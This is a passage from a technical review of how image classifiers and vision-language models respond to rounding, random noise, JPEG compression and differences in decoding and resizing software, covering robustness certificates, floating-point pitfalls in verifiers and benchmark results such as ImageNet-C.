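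A certificate applies to one trained model, and retraining can greatly change how many inputs get a certificate. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices. They ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test images per network. Accuracy was nearly identical across the networks, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, but the share of images with a certificate at a radius of 0.007 averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

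Part of this spread may come from the verifier. Le and Cao allowed five minutes per image, and a robust prediction that takes longer to prove counts as uncertified. Networks trained from different seeds may therefore differ in how easy they are to verify as well as in how robust they are.

On photographs of frost on Mars, the spread between seeds was smaller, at 5 to 12 points. With only 100 images, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of nearly 5 points, which may be why the ranking of seeds on half the images poorly predicted their ranking on the other half. For rounding, the low share of images with certificates matters more than the spread. On average, only 39% of the Mars images had a certificate at a radius of 0.0009 (at most 0.23 pixel levels), and a certificate that covers rounding to 8 bits requires more than twice that radius.

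### Lipschitz constants and Gaussian noise

If the noise has a known distribution, a bound on the probability of a flip can cover much larger noise than a worst-case proof. One such bound uses a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast a function can change: moving the input a Euclidean distance r changes the output by at most L·r. Let m be the classifier's margin, the score of the predicted class minus the highest rival score. If the noise n is independent and Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every value, then

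P(flip) ≤ exp(−M² / (2L²σ²)),

where M is the average of m(x + n) over the noise and must be positive. This average can differ from the margin without noise, so the developer has to bound it separately or estimate it from samples.

The formula does not contain the dimension d, so image size alone does not loosen the bound. The bound also covers idealised rounding, in which the errors are uniform and independent. A uniform error of width Δ can be written as a function of a standard Gaussian variable, and the slope of that function is at most Δ/√(2π), so the bound holds with σ = 0.40Δ. The error's true standard deviation is 0.29Δ, so this substitution makes the bound somewhat looser.

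The bound is reasonable when L is accurate. For the linear classifier above, L = √13 ≈ 3.6. With σ = 0.05, the true flip probability is 0.28% and the bound is 2.1%. Overestimating L by a factor of 2 raises the bound to 38%, and overestimating it by a factor of 10 raises the bound to 96%.

Overestimates of this size are common for deep networks. The usual method multiplies together the most that each layer can amplify a change. Ten layers that can each double a change give L = 1,024, even if no input change doubles at all ten. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes global Lipschitz bounds as very loose for expressive networks. Some developers avoid the problem by designing networks to have a small Lipschitz constant, but this restricts the functions the networks can learn.

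### Linear bounds combined with a noise distribution

Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, reuse the linear formulas of a worst-case verifier. For all inputs within ±ε per value of x, the verifier supplies weights A and a constant b such that the margin over one rival class is at least A·x′ + b at every such input x′. Let μ = A·x + b be the value of this lower bound at x itself. If μ is positive, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sums of independent bounded variables, gives

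P(flip to that rival) ≤ exp(−μ² / (2ε²‖A‖₂²)).

The errors must be independent, symmetric around zero and no larger than ε. For rounding, ε = Δ/2. Weng and colleagues name quantisation and preprocessing as sources of such noise, but preprocessing errors are rarely independent.

A worst-case certificate requires μ > ε‖A‖₁, while a 99.99% guarantee requires only μ > 4.3ε‖A‖₂. For a linear classifier with 3,072 random Gaussian weights, the 99.99% guarantee allows noise about ten times as large. With fewer than 19 equal weights, it allows no more noise than the worst-case certificate, so it is unsuitable for sensor tables with few columns.

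Neural networks gain much less than this. With a 99.99% guarantee, PROVEN increased the radius by 79% for a tiny MNIST network with 20 neurons per layer. For CIFAR-10 networks with five and seven layers, the gains were 16% and 11%, and only 1.6% with an older bounding method. The linear formulas limit the gain because they must hold at every point within ±ε and they loosen quickly as ε grows. For the five-layer network, lowering the guarantee from 99.99% to 5% increased the radius only from 0.00264 to 0.00265.

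Even a small increase in the radius can matter for 8-bit images. For the seven-layer network, the average worst-case radius over ten images was 0.48 pixel levels, just under the 0.5 needed to cover rounding. PROVEN raised it to 0.53 with almost no extra computation.

Hoeffding's inequality is itself conservative because it also covers errors that always equal +ε or −ε, which have three times the variance of uniform errors. For uniform errors alone, the exponent could be three times as large.

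Weng and colleagues also treat Gaussian noise, including noise correlated between pixels. With covariance matrix Σ, the probability of keeping the label is at least about Φ(μ/√(AΣAᵀ)). The bound is approximate because the linear formulas hold only within ±ε, and Gaussian noise can exceed that range. They limit the standard deviation to at most ε/3, so that each pixel's noise stays in range at least 99.7% of the time. But at ε/3, if the errors are independent, all 784 pixels of an MNIST image stay in range at once only about 12% of the time.

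### Bounds from samples

Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, do without the linear formulas. They draw N noisy inputs and compute the margin for each. If all the margins are non-negative and

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + 1),

then the flip probability is at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ. Here ε is a probability, not a noise size. The required number of samples does not depend on the size of the network or the number of inputs, and the noise can have any distribution. *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise* (2020) makes the same case for sampling, since earlier methods often required ReLU networks or independent errors.

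The formula comes from a general theorem on optimisation with random constraints, and it is cautious. For ε = 0.1% and δ = 0.00001, it requires about 25,000 samples. The condition amounts to seeing no flips, so the exact zero-failure calculation from the section on sampling also applies, and it requires only about 11,500.

Anderson and Sojoudi searched for the largest uniform noise that each MNIST network tolerates. The table gives their results, averaged over ten images and converted to pixel levels. The probabilistic columns allow a flip probability of up to 0.1%. All the figures consider only one rival class per image, chosen at random.

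| Layers × neurons per layer | Worst-case proof | PROVEN | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 20 | ±7.0 levels | ±12.4 levels | ±89 levels |
| 2 × 1,024 | ±8.1 levels | ±14.1 levels | ±155 levels |
| 3 × 1,024 | ±6.1 levels | ±9.0 levels | ±165 levels |
| 4 × 1,024 | ±2.5 levels | ±3.3 levels | ±145 levels |

For the smallest network, the sample-based radius is 13 times the worst-case radius, close to the factor of about 12 that the √d estimate gives for 784 random Gaussian weights. For the largest network, the factor is 59. Tolerance to random noise hardly changes between the larger networks, so the extra gap probably comes mostly from the worst-case proof, which gives looser bounds for deeper networks.

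The sampling results also show how much a guarantee depends on the noise distribution it assumes. Noise of ±145 levels corresponds to a rounding step of 290, which is wider than the whole range from black to white. Rounding with that step would turn every image a uniform grey. The certificate assumes independent noise, so it doesn't apply to this kind of rounding.

Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021), in *CC-Cert*, try to certify very small flip probabilities with fewer samples, by using how far the class probabilities move as well as whether the label changes. Let Z be the largest change in any class probability, and let q be half the gap between the top two probabilities without noise. The label can change only if Z ≥ q. For any t > 0, the Chernoff–Cramér inequality gives

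P(Z ≥ q) ≤ E[exp(tZ)] / exp(tq).

The average E[exp(tZ)] is unknown, so the method estimates it from 200 samples and chooses the t that gives the smallest bound. It repeats this 30 times, takes the largest of the 30 bounds and divides it by 0.9 as a safety margin. The method works for any random change, including shifts in brightness or contrast that affect all pixels together.

The proof that this procedure rarely underestimates the bound assumes that exp(tZ) has a standard deviation about equal to its mean. Under that assumption, the chance of an underestimate is below one in a hundred trillion. If the standard deviation is 100 times the mean, the same formula only limits that chance to 99%, which is useless. Rare failures can make the standard deviation this large. Suppose one noisy version in 10,000 flips the prediction and the rest hardly change the probabilities. All 6,000 samples then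 miss the failure 55% of the time, and the calculated bound can be far below one in 10,000. Guarantees such as 10⁻¹⁰ therefore depend on the assumption about Z, which the samples cannot confirm.

In tests on 500 CIFAR-10 images with brightness changes of up to 40%, the method certified 55.2% of images for an ordinary network at a flip probability of 10⁻⁴. In a direct test at a grid of brightness settings, the network classified 58.4% of images correctly at every setting. The gap was wider for contrast changes, where the method certified 69.6% of images and the direct test gave 91.6%.

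### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier that is easier to certify. Given a base classifier f, the smoothed classifier G adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, runs f on each copy and returns the most common label. If f returns this label with probability at least p > 1/2, Cohen and colleagues prove that G returns the same label for every input within a Euclidean distance of

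R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a Gaussian variable falls with probability p. With σ = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 and p = 0.99, R = 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58.

The proof considers the worst-case base classifier with the same p, which has a flat boundary perpendicular to the change. Moving the input a distance r towards this boundary lowers the probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). This stays above one half as long as r < σΦ⁻¹(p), so the label keeps its majority within that radius. No larger radius can be proved from p alone.

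The certificate applies to the noise-averaged classifier G, not to the original f. A tiny change to x may still change f's prediction even if G has a large certified radius there. A developer who wants the guarantee has to deploy G, which means running f many times for every prediction. In practice, certification uses samples to find a lower confidence limit for p. With the usual 100,000 samples and a 0.1% chance of error, the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, even if every sample gets the same label.

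Smoothing works with any network, however large. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct predictions for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5. Larger radii require more noise, which lowers accuracy. The smoothed classifier was right on 67% of unchanged images with noise of σ = 0.25, but on 44% with σ = 1. At σ = 1, only 12% of images had a certificate at a radius of 3.

For a 224 by 224 colour image, a radius of 0.58 corresponds to an RMS change of 0.38 pixel levels. Rounding to 8 bits typically produces an RMS change of 0.29 levels, which the certificate covers, but the certificate does not cover the extreme case in which every value is off by half a level. Rounding to 3 bits typically moves the image a distance of 14, far beyond these radii. The same radius allows a larger change per value in a smaller image because fewer values contribute to the distance. For a CIFAR-10 image,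 it allows an RMS change of 2.7 levels, which covers typical rounding to 5 bits.

Smoothing also covers differences between decoders and resizing programs, because the change does not have to be random or independent. A developer can compute the difference between two versions of an image and compare its length with R. However, a few large changes at sharp edges can exceed the radius. For example, changing four colour values by 75 levels each gives a difference with a length above 0.58.

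### Rounding errors inside the computation

These proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round the result of almost every calculation. Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers have about seven significant digits, so both the classifier and the verifier introduce small errors. Different software may add the same numbers in a different order and get a slightly different total. For values near 1, the errors are around 10⁻⁷, tens of thousands of times smaller than one pixel level, so they rarely change a prediction on an ordinary image. They can still make a proof wrong if the certified margin is just as small.

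Jia and Rinard searched for such cases with an exact verifier, MIPVerify. They darkened each image until its margin was barely enough for a certificate, used the verifier to find the permitted change that came closest to flipping the label, and then tried tiny random variations of that change. They ran 320 tests, using 32 images from each of two datasets and five implementations of the same network calculation. In 82 of the tests, they found a permitted change that flipped the label despite the certificate. A fast convolution method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

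The failure rate for ordinary images should be much lower, because Jia and Rinard deliberately moved their images to the edge of certification. CROWN, a looser verifier and an ancestor of α,β-CROWN, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images and none of the darkened ones, so its imprecision prevented false certificates here. Jia and Rinard then built a network for which CROWN also gave a false certificate. That matters when a buyer relies on a certificate for a network from an untrusted supplier.

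In the 2025 competition, some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another. The organisers therefore scored the tools twice, and the second time they accepted counterexamples that fell short of a violation by up to 10⁻⁶. Excluding SobolBox, which relies on sampling, wrong or unsupported answers rose from 7 in the first scoring to 58 in the second, though α,β-CROWN had none in either.

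A verifier can avoid false proofs by rounding its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up. The bounds must also allow for rounding errors in the software that runs the classifier, so a proof for one implementation may not hold for a faster one or for a chip with lower precision. Alternatively, the network can use coarsely rounded weights and intermediate values. If their products are all multiples of a step size, and that step is more than twice the largest possible error, rounding to the nearest multiple removes the error.

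Rounding can cause randomized smoothing to certify a radius that is too large. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) constructs a classifier that subtracts 210/255 from a value, adds it back and checks whether the result equals the original value. In exact arithmetic the check always succeeds. In floating-point arithmetic it almost always succeeds if the value came from adding noise to 210/255, but only 46% of the time if the noise was added to 0. The usual procedure certified a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, even though the smoothed classifier gives a different label at 0, which is only 0.82 away.

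The proof fails because it assumes that noisy versions of two nearby inputs overlap heavily. In floating-point arithmetic, the last digits of a noisy value depend on the original value, so a classifier can use them to tell the two inputs apart. In a CIFAR-10 version of the example, raising 512 random values by one pixel level, a distance of less than 0.09, changed the smoothed label. Voráček and Hein built these classifiers deliberately and found no substantial errors in the certificates of the ordinary classifiers they tested.

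One proposed procedure is sound for inputs with a finite set of levels, such as 8-bit images, and takes almost no extra computation. It treats the levels as a grid, on which noise can be added exactly. If a pixel value x is a multiple of the grid step, rounding x + n to the grid gives the same result as adding the rounded noise to x. Software can therefore draw the noise in whole steps and add it with integer arithmetic, so the last digits contain no rounding error that depends on x. The smoothing theorem still applies because it allows any base classifier, and the rounding counts as part of that classifier. An 8-bit image is already on such a grid, but an image that software has resized in floating point has to be rounded back to one first.

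## Experiments with added noise, fewer bits and compression

Certificates for photographs cover only small changes, so most evidence about larger ones comes from experiments. A researcher changes the test images by a known amount, runs the classifier again and compares the results. This works for any network and any kind of change, but each result holds only for the images and settings tested.

### Early tests of noise and compression

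Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, tested four networks on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, ten for each of its 1,000 classes. They blurred the photographs, lowered the contrast, compressed them, or added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 100 pixel levels. Even the weakest noise was slightly larger than the typical error of 3-bit rounding. At a standard deviation of 90, average accuracy was below 20%, although people could still easily recognise the pictures. The two deeper networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, lost accuracy more slowly than the other two.

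Compression did much less harm. JPEG software has a quality setting that runs up to 100, and lower settings round the cosine weights more coarsely. Accuracy hardly changed as the setting dropped from 100 to 20, and began to fall only below about 10.

To see why noise and blur were so harmful, Dodge and Karam examined how the layers of VGG-16 responded to a picture of a Persian cat. Noise activated many of the filters in the first layer, and the disturbance continued through to the last layer. Blur barely changed the first layer's responses, but the small differences grew in later layers.

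### ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced two standard datasets for testing classifiers on altered images. One of them, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's validation photographs, each at five severities. The corruptions include three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, and JPEG compression.

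The corruption error for each kind of corruption is the sum of the model's error rates over the five severities, divided by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over all 15 kinds. The relative mCE first subtracts each model's error on clean images, so it measures how much accuracy the model loses when images are corrupted.

AlexNet scores 100% on both measures by definition. ResNet-50, a later network that many studies still use, has an mCE of 76.7% but a relative mCE of 105%. It makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images because it makes fewer on clean ones, and it actually loses slightly more accuracy. Multiplying the published ratios by AlexNet's error rates gives ResNet-50's error rates, averaged over the five severities:

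| Images | AlexNet error | ResNet-50 error | Accuracy drop, AlexNet | Accuracy drop, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 43.5% | 23.9% | – | – |
| Gaussian noise | 89% | 71% | 45 points | 47 points |
| Shot noise | 89% | 73% | 46 points | 49 points |
| JPEG compression | 61% | 47% | 17 points | 23 points |
| Brightness | 57% | 32% | 13 points | 8 points |

These numbers depend on how the software applies the corruption. ImageNet-C stores its images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so its noisy images also contain some compression error. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, applied the corruptions in memory. Their ResNet-50 correctly classified 45% of images with Gaussian noise, compared with about 29% in the original benchmark, although its accuracy on clean images was almost the same (76.2%). The extra compression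 may explain part of the gap, but the two groups also used different software and separately trained networks.

ImageNet-P turns each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 frames with very small changes and measures how often a classifier's prediction changes. For noise, Hendrycks and Dietterich compare the prediction for each frame with the prediction for the clean photograph. For gradual changes, such as rotation, they compare it with the prediction for the previous frame. They call the share of changed predictions the "flip probability" and divide it by AlexNet's to get the "flip rate".

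Gaussian noise described as minute changed 23.7% of AlexNet's predictions and 14% of ResNet-50's. Shot noise changed 17% of ResNet-50's predictions, and small steps in brightness changed 3%. Larger networks were more stable. Averaged over all ten kinds of change, ResNet-50's flip probability was 58% of AlexNet's, and ResNeXt-101's was 43% of AlexNet's.

### Recent models

Large networks trained on much more data now do better on ImageNet-C. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter image model that, with a linear classifier on top, was the most robust to these corruptions of the models it compared. But extensive training does not guarantee stability. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares three models that match images with text. ALIGN's performance at recognising people fell close to chance under minimal noise, while CLIP and SigLIP remained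 robust.

Newer benchmarks test vision-language models, which answer written questions about a picture. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 of them under 133 kinds and levels of image change. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures, roughly 65 to 90% of the mild changes lowered a model's accuracy by at most one percentage point. Even severe noise and compression often had little effect on accuracy, but mild glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels, lowered it by about 8 points on average. Upsampling and elastic distortion, which change where things appear in the picture, lowered it by up to 34 points.

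Saxena and colleagues measure accuracy on 869 questions, so one percentage point is about nine questions. Many answers could change while accuracy drops by less than a point, if newly correct answers offset most of the newly wrong ones.

When noise reduces accuracy, training can recover part of the loss. In *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026), severe noise lowered a LLaVA model's score on a set of visual questions from 61.9 to 57.4. When training included an added denoising objective, the score fell from 63.5 to 60.4.

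*Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026) tested three versions of Qwen2-VL on 100 food photographs with four possible answers each. Reducing the brightness to 15% and adding noise lowered accuracy to about 60% for both 2-billion-parameter versions and 80% for the 7-billion-parameter one. The test doesn't separate the effect of noise from that of darkness, and with 100 images each figure is uncertain by 8 to 10 percentage points in either direction.

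However, the larger model's probabilities helped identify predictions that might be wrong. Ferdous set a confidence threshold at which the model gave an answer for 90% of the clean images. At the same threshold, it gave an answer for only 39% of the darkest, noisiest images, and all those answers were right.

### Fewer bits

Few experiments directly vary the bit depth of the input. The main ones on photographs are by Franceschi and colleagues, who found that most images kept their label at about 3 bits, and by Chen and colleagues, who found that the same depth lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 11 points. These results are compatible, since most images can keep their label even when accuracy falls by that much.

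VLM-RobustBench also includes posterising, which reduces the number of colour levels. On MMBench, only upsampling, elastic distortion and zoom blur at high severity did more harm than flipping the picture vertically. Even severe posterising therefore did no more harm than the flip. This is a loose upper bound on the effect of posterising, but it covers large modern models.

Gubian, Boni and Petri (2006), in *Data Uncertainty Sensitivity Analysis for Reduced Complexity SVM Classifiers*, studied bit depth for tables of sensor readings. They wanted classifiers simple enough to run on small wireless sensors with little memory and power. They tested support vector machines on public datasets with a few hundred examples each. They scaled every column to between −1 and 1, then rounded the values to between 2 and 8 bits or added Gaussian noise. They ran each test on five random splits of the data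 into training and test sets.

The average error changed little with the number of bits or the amount of noise, and varied far more between the five divisions. This result is encouraging for low-cost sensors, but the test could not have detected a small effect. If a third of a 300-example dataset is used for testing, an error rate of 10% has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points from chance alone.

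Two-bit rounding is also less extreme than it may seem. Its four levels between −1 and 1 are 0.5 apart, so the typical error under the uniform model is 0.14. If values are spread evenly over the range, the signal has 16 times the power of the error, a ratio of 12 decibels. Gubian and colleagues also tested Gaussian noise at ratios as low as 5 decibels, where the noise has almost a third of the signal's power.

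Speech recognition research has long concentrated on everyday disturbances such as street noise, chatter and wind. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that speech researchers have standard sets of noisy recordings and improve robustness by standardising the statistics of the sound before recognition. They tried a similar step on images by evening out local contrast, and after brief retraining, ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) fell from 76.7% to 74.5%. Background sound is very different from rounding error, so a speech recogniser's accuracy on noisy recordings does not show how few bits it needs.

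### Why the pattern of the noise matters

Two changes with the same RMS size can affect a classifier's predictions very differently. Yin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to spatial frequency. Any picture is a sum of waves, from broad changes in brightness (low frequencies) to fine texture and sharp edges (high frequencies). Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, while independent pixel noise has equal energy at every frequency, so the noise is strongest relative to the photograph in the fine detail. Fog and reduced contrast mostly change the low frequencies.

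Classifiers use both low and high frequencies. When Yin and colleagues removed nearly all the fine detail from ImageNet photographs, a network trained on the remaining blobs of colour classified over 30% of the photographs correctly. A network trained only on high frequencies, which contain detail that people can hardly see, reached 50%.

They then measured sensitivity one frequency at a time by adding a single wave to every test image and recording the error rate. A wave of length v in a colour channel with N pixels has an RMS size of v/√N. On ImageNet they used v = 15.7 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which gives an RMS size of 15.7/224 = 0.07 per pixel, or 18 pixel levels. The standard network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, and some of these waves reduced its accuracy to below 30%. With v = 24, or 27 levels per pixel, the most harmful waves reduced it to below 10%,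 although people could still recognise the pictures.

For comparison, Dodge and Karam needed independent noise of 90 levels to bring the accuracy of their older networks below 20%. This difference fits the theory for random noise, because a single wave concentrates its whole change to the image in one direction instead of spreading it over all of them.

*Later Is Better* (2026) compares noise types in two small vision transformers that merge image patches to save computation. DeiT-S classified 50.4% of images correctly under severe blue noise, which is concentrated in fine detail, and 66.4% under severe brownish noise, which is concentrated in broad patterns. ViT-S scored 53.1% and 60.4%. The two noises may differ in RMS size at the same severity, so frequency may explain only part of these gaps.

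### Training on noisy images

Adding noise to the training images makes a network rely less on fine detail. Yin and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise of a randomly chosen size, up to a standard deviation of 102 pixel levels. They compared it with standard training and with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image edits that its designers had tuned for accuracy on clean images. The table gives accuracy, averaged over five severities for the corrupted images:

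| Test images | Standard training | Gaussian noise training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2% | 74.3% | 77.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 69.6% | 58.0% |
| Shot noise | 42.9% | 68.2% | 58.5% |
| JPEG compression | 66.3% | 70.0% | 68.9% |
| Frosted glass blur | 41.9% | 52.2% | 50.7% |
| Fog | 57.2% | 47.4% | 65.3% |
| Low contrast | 44.5% | 35.8% | 56.6% |
| Average of 12 corruptions | 50.9% | 57.4% | 58.8% |

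Training with added noise raised accuracy by about 25 points on noisy images and almost 4 on JPEG-compressed ones, but lowered it by about 2 points on clean images, 10 in fog and 9 at low contrast. A camera maker's tone curve also changes brightness and contrast over wide areas, so a classifier trained to ignore pixel noise might become more sensitive to a change of camera.

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) reported more positive results in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. They found that well-tuned training on Gaussian and speckle noise also helped against corruptions the network had not seen, and easily matched the best earlier results on ImageNet-C. This is compatible with Yin's result, because average accuracy over many corruptions can rise while accuracy on fog and contrast falls. In Yin's test, the average rose by 6.5 points.

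Adding low-frequency noise to the training images does not fix a network's weakness on foggy images. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with random noise that had the same average strength as fog at every frequency. Its accuracy in the densest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that networks can ignore high frequencies more easily because photographs carry more of their information in low ones. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) also describes robustness to low-frequency changes as harder to achieve.

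Training cannot recover information that noise has destroyed. In *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Noisy Images*, Nazaré, Paranhos da Costa and colleagues trained a separate network for each amount of noise and tested it on images with the same amount. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 81.9% without noise, 80.1% with a standard deviation of 10 levels and 66.1% with 50. The noise at 10 levels, which is about as large as 3-bit rounding error, lowered accuracy by about 2 points even though the network had trained on it. On MNIST digits, noise with a standard deviation of 50 lowered accuracy by less than half a point.

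Removing the noise first often made classification worse. Nazaré and colleagues cleaned the images with non-local means, which averages similar patches. At a noise standard deviation of 50, this reduced the typical pixel error on CIFAR-10 from about 46 levels to 27. But accuracy still fell from 66.1% to 62.8%, even with a network trained on cleaned images. The cleaning probably blurred useful detail. Hendrycks and Dietterich found the same problem on ImageNet-C, where non-local means raised ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 82.1%.

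A filter suited to the noise can still help. Nazaré and colleagues used a median filter on images with salt-and-pepper noise, which replaces random pixels with black or white. When the noise affected half the pixels, the filter raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 54.0% to 66.3%.

### Noise before and after resizing

Noise that looks strong in the original photograph may be weak when it reaches the model. If software shrinks a picture by averaging blocks of k × k pixels, independent errors become k times smaller. Shrinking a picture from 1,344 to 224 pixels across gives k = 6, so independent noise of 12 levels falls to 2. Patterns much wider than a block stay almost unchanged.

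Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, show how much this affects an experiment. They gave vision-language models pictures that contradict expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on one shoulder where a model would expect a parrot. They then added blur or noise and recorded whether the model answered from the picture or from its expectation. Their statistical model is

log-odds of following the picture = a · log τ − b · π + c,

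where π is the strength of the expectation and τ is the clarity of the picture. For noise with standard deviation σ, they set τ = 1/(1 + (σ/8)²). The weight a measures how much clarity matters.

Three of the models always receive a small image, 224 or 336 pixels across. When Vankadaru and DuTell degraded the full-size image, the weights for these models were 0.06, 0.07 and −0.01, so blur and noise had almost no effect. When they applied the same levels of blur and noise after resizing, the weights rose to 0.31, 0.31 and 0.33. Two other models, one that splits the image into tiles and one that limits the number of pixels, showed the same pattern.

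Suppose a model follows a clear picture 73% of the time. At σ = 32, where τ is 1/17, it would still follow the picture about 70% of the time if the weight a were 0.06, but only 53% of the time if a were 0.31, with the other terms unchanged.

Clarity also affected recent commercial models, with a positive weight for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The changed answers followed the models' prior expectations rather than being random mistakes. In a collection of photographs, noise could therefore make common objects appear more often in the predictions and unusual ones less often.

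Vankadaru and DuTell recommend stating noise levels in pixels of the model's input. Adding noise after resizing tests the classifier, while adding it to the original photograph tests the whole system, including the noise reduction from resizing. Both tests are useful, but a developer can't compare their results without knowing k and the resizing method. Saxena and colleagues degrade the picture before the model's software processes it, so resizing may explain some of the noise tolerance they report.

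The same distinction applies to rounding. If a camera rounds a full-size photograph to 3 bits and the errors are independent, averaging 6 × 6 blocks reduces the typical error from 9.2 levels to 1.5. In a smooth, noiseless patch of sky, all 36 pixels have the same error, so averaging doesn't reduce it. Rounding the picture to 3 bits after resizing leaves the full error everywhere.

### Compression and fine detail

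Most tests of compression involve identifying what a picture shows, which can usually be done even with heavy compression. Ferdous found that JPEG compression at quality settings of 30, 15 and 7 barely affected food recognition. At 7, however, the larger model was 13 percentage points more accurate than the smaller one at the same weight precision. The smaller model's accuracy was therefore at most 87%, and heavy compression may have reduced it.

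Tasks that depend on small details may be less tolerant of compression. Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, tested nine vision-language models on a relative-depth task from the BLINK benchmark, in which the model has to decide which of two marked points in a picture is closer to the camera. They also used MME, a benchmark with more general questions about pictures. They ran both at JPEG quality settings of 70, 80 and 90 and at the software's default. People can hardly see the differences between these settings.

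On the depth task, the ranking of the models changed considerably between settings, while on MME only one pair changed places. Feng and colleagues attribute this difference to the finer visual information that the depth task requires.

The ranking exaggerates the effect, however, because several models had almost equal scores. The published scores for the depth task correspond to 85 questions, and five of the nine models were within two correct answers of each other, so one or two changed answers were enough to reorder them. If the scores on MME were further apart, its rankings would be more stable even with the same share of changed answers. Counting changed answers on both tasks would be a fairer comparison. Running the same JPEG setting twice would show how many answers change without any difference in compression.

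In the theory of random noise, errors cancel less when a decision depends on fewer values, which is a reason to expect more trouble with fine detail. For a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, the tolerated noise is at most about 35 times the worst-case distance, compared with 388 times for a whole image. JPEG errors cancel even less reliably because they are not independent within a block.

Vankadaru and DuTell's experiments with single objects support this reasoning. In ten of the eleven models, blurring only the object that contradicted the model's expectation clearly weakened the model's preference for the right answer. Greying out an equally large area elsewhere had almost no effect. In the four models they tested with a smaller object, halving the object's size also weakened the preference. Compression can therefore change the answer while leaving most of a picture intact, if it damages the few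 pixels that matter. This may happen with detectors of AI-generated images, which often rely on fine texture.

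## Experiments that swap the preprocessing software

Most of the noise in the experiments above came from a formula. Swapping the preprocessing software tests a change that happens in real deployments. Researchers decode or resize the same files with another program, keep the classifier unchanged and compare the results.

### Why correct programs disagree

A JPEG decoder turns the stored cosine weights back into pixels. *SysNoise* gives the formula, which for an 8 by 8 block is

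f[m, n] = Σₖ Σₗ α(k) α(l) F(k, l) cos((2m + 1)πk/16) cos((2n + 1)πl/16).

Here F(k, l) are the weights, and α is √(1/8) for index 0 and √(2/8) for the others. Fast decoders regroup this sum to save multiplications. Regrouping would not change the result in exact arithmetic, but many fast decoders also store the cosines as rounded fractions. Storing cos(π/16) = 0.98079 as 251/256 = 0.98047 shifts a pattern with an amplitude of 100 levels by up to 0.03 levels. After the final rounding, a shift of that size changes about 3% of the pixels by a full level.

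Colour conversion adds another difference. Some hardware decoders output video in a format that stores brightness (Y) and two colour values (U and V) instead of red, green and blue. *SysNoise* lists two formulas for converting back to red, green and blue, one with decimals and one with whole-number arithmetic. An orange pixel with red 200, green 120 and blue 50 becomes Y = 133, U = 85 and V = 168 after conversion and rounding. In this example, the decimal formula turns these values back into 200, 121 and 49, while the whole-number formula recovers the original 200, 120 and 50. Larger differences arise because such formats usually store only one pair of colour values for every four pixels. One program copies the pair to all four, while another interpolates between neighbouring pairs, and the results can differ by many levels along the edge of a red sign.

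Resizing leaves the most room for choice. *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (Shocher, 2026) breaks it into four steps: finding where each output pixel falls in the original picture, collecting the pixels around that point, giving each a weight, and adding up the weighted values. Counting from zero, output pixel n falls at position n/s + ½(1/s − 1), where s is the scale. Shrinking a row of eight pixels to two (s = 1/4) puts the output pixels at positions 1.5 and 5.5.

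Suppose the row shows a fence with dark posts: 40, 200, 200, 40, 200, 200, 40, 200. Five common methods give these results:

| Method | First output pixel | Second output pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, copying the first pixel of each four | 40 | 200 |
| Nearest neighbour, copying the pixel just right of centre | 200 | 40 |
| Bilinear, without anti-aliasing | 200 | 120 |
| Area averaging | 120 | 160 |
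| Bilinear, with anti-aliasing | 143 | 143 |

Two pixels can't represent posts this close together. Nearest-neighbour and plain bilinear resizing sample only one or two pixels out of every four, so the result depends on whether those pixels fall on a post. Across a whole picture, this creates false coarse patterns, called aliasing. Anti-aliasing widens the filter in proportion to the reduction, which turns the fence an even grey. For the first output pixel, the first six input pixels then have weights of 0.625, 0.875, 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125, and dividing the weighted sum of 500 by the total weight of 3.5 gives 143.

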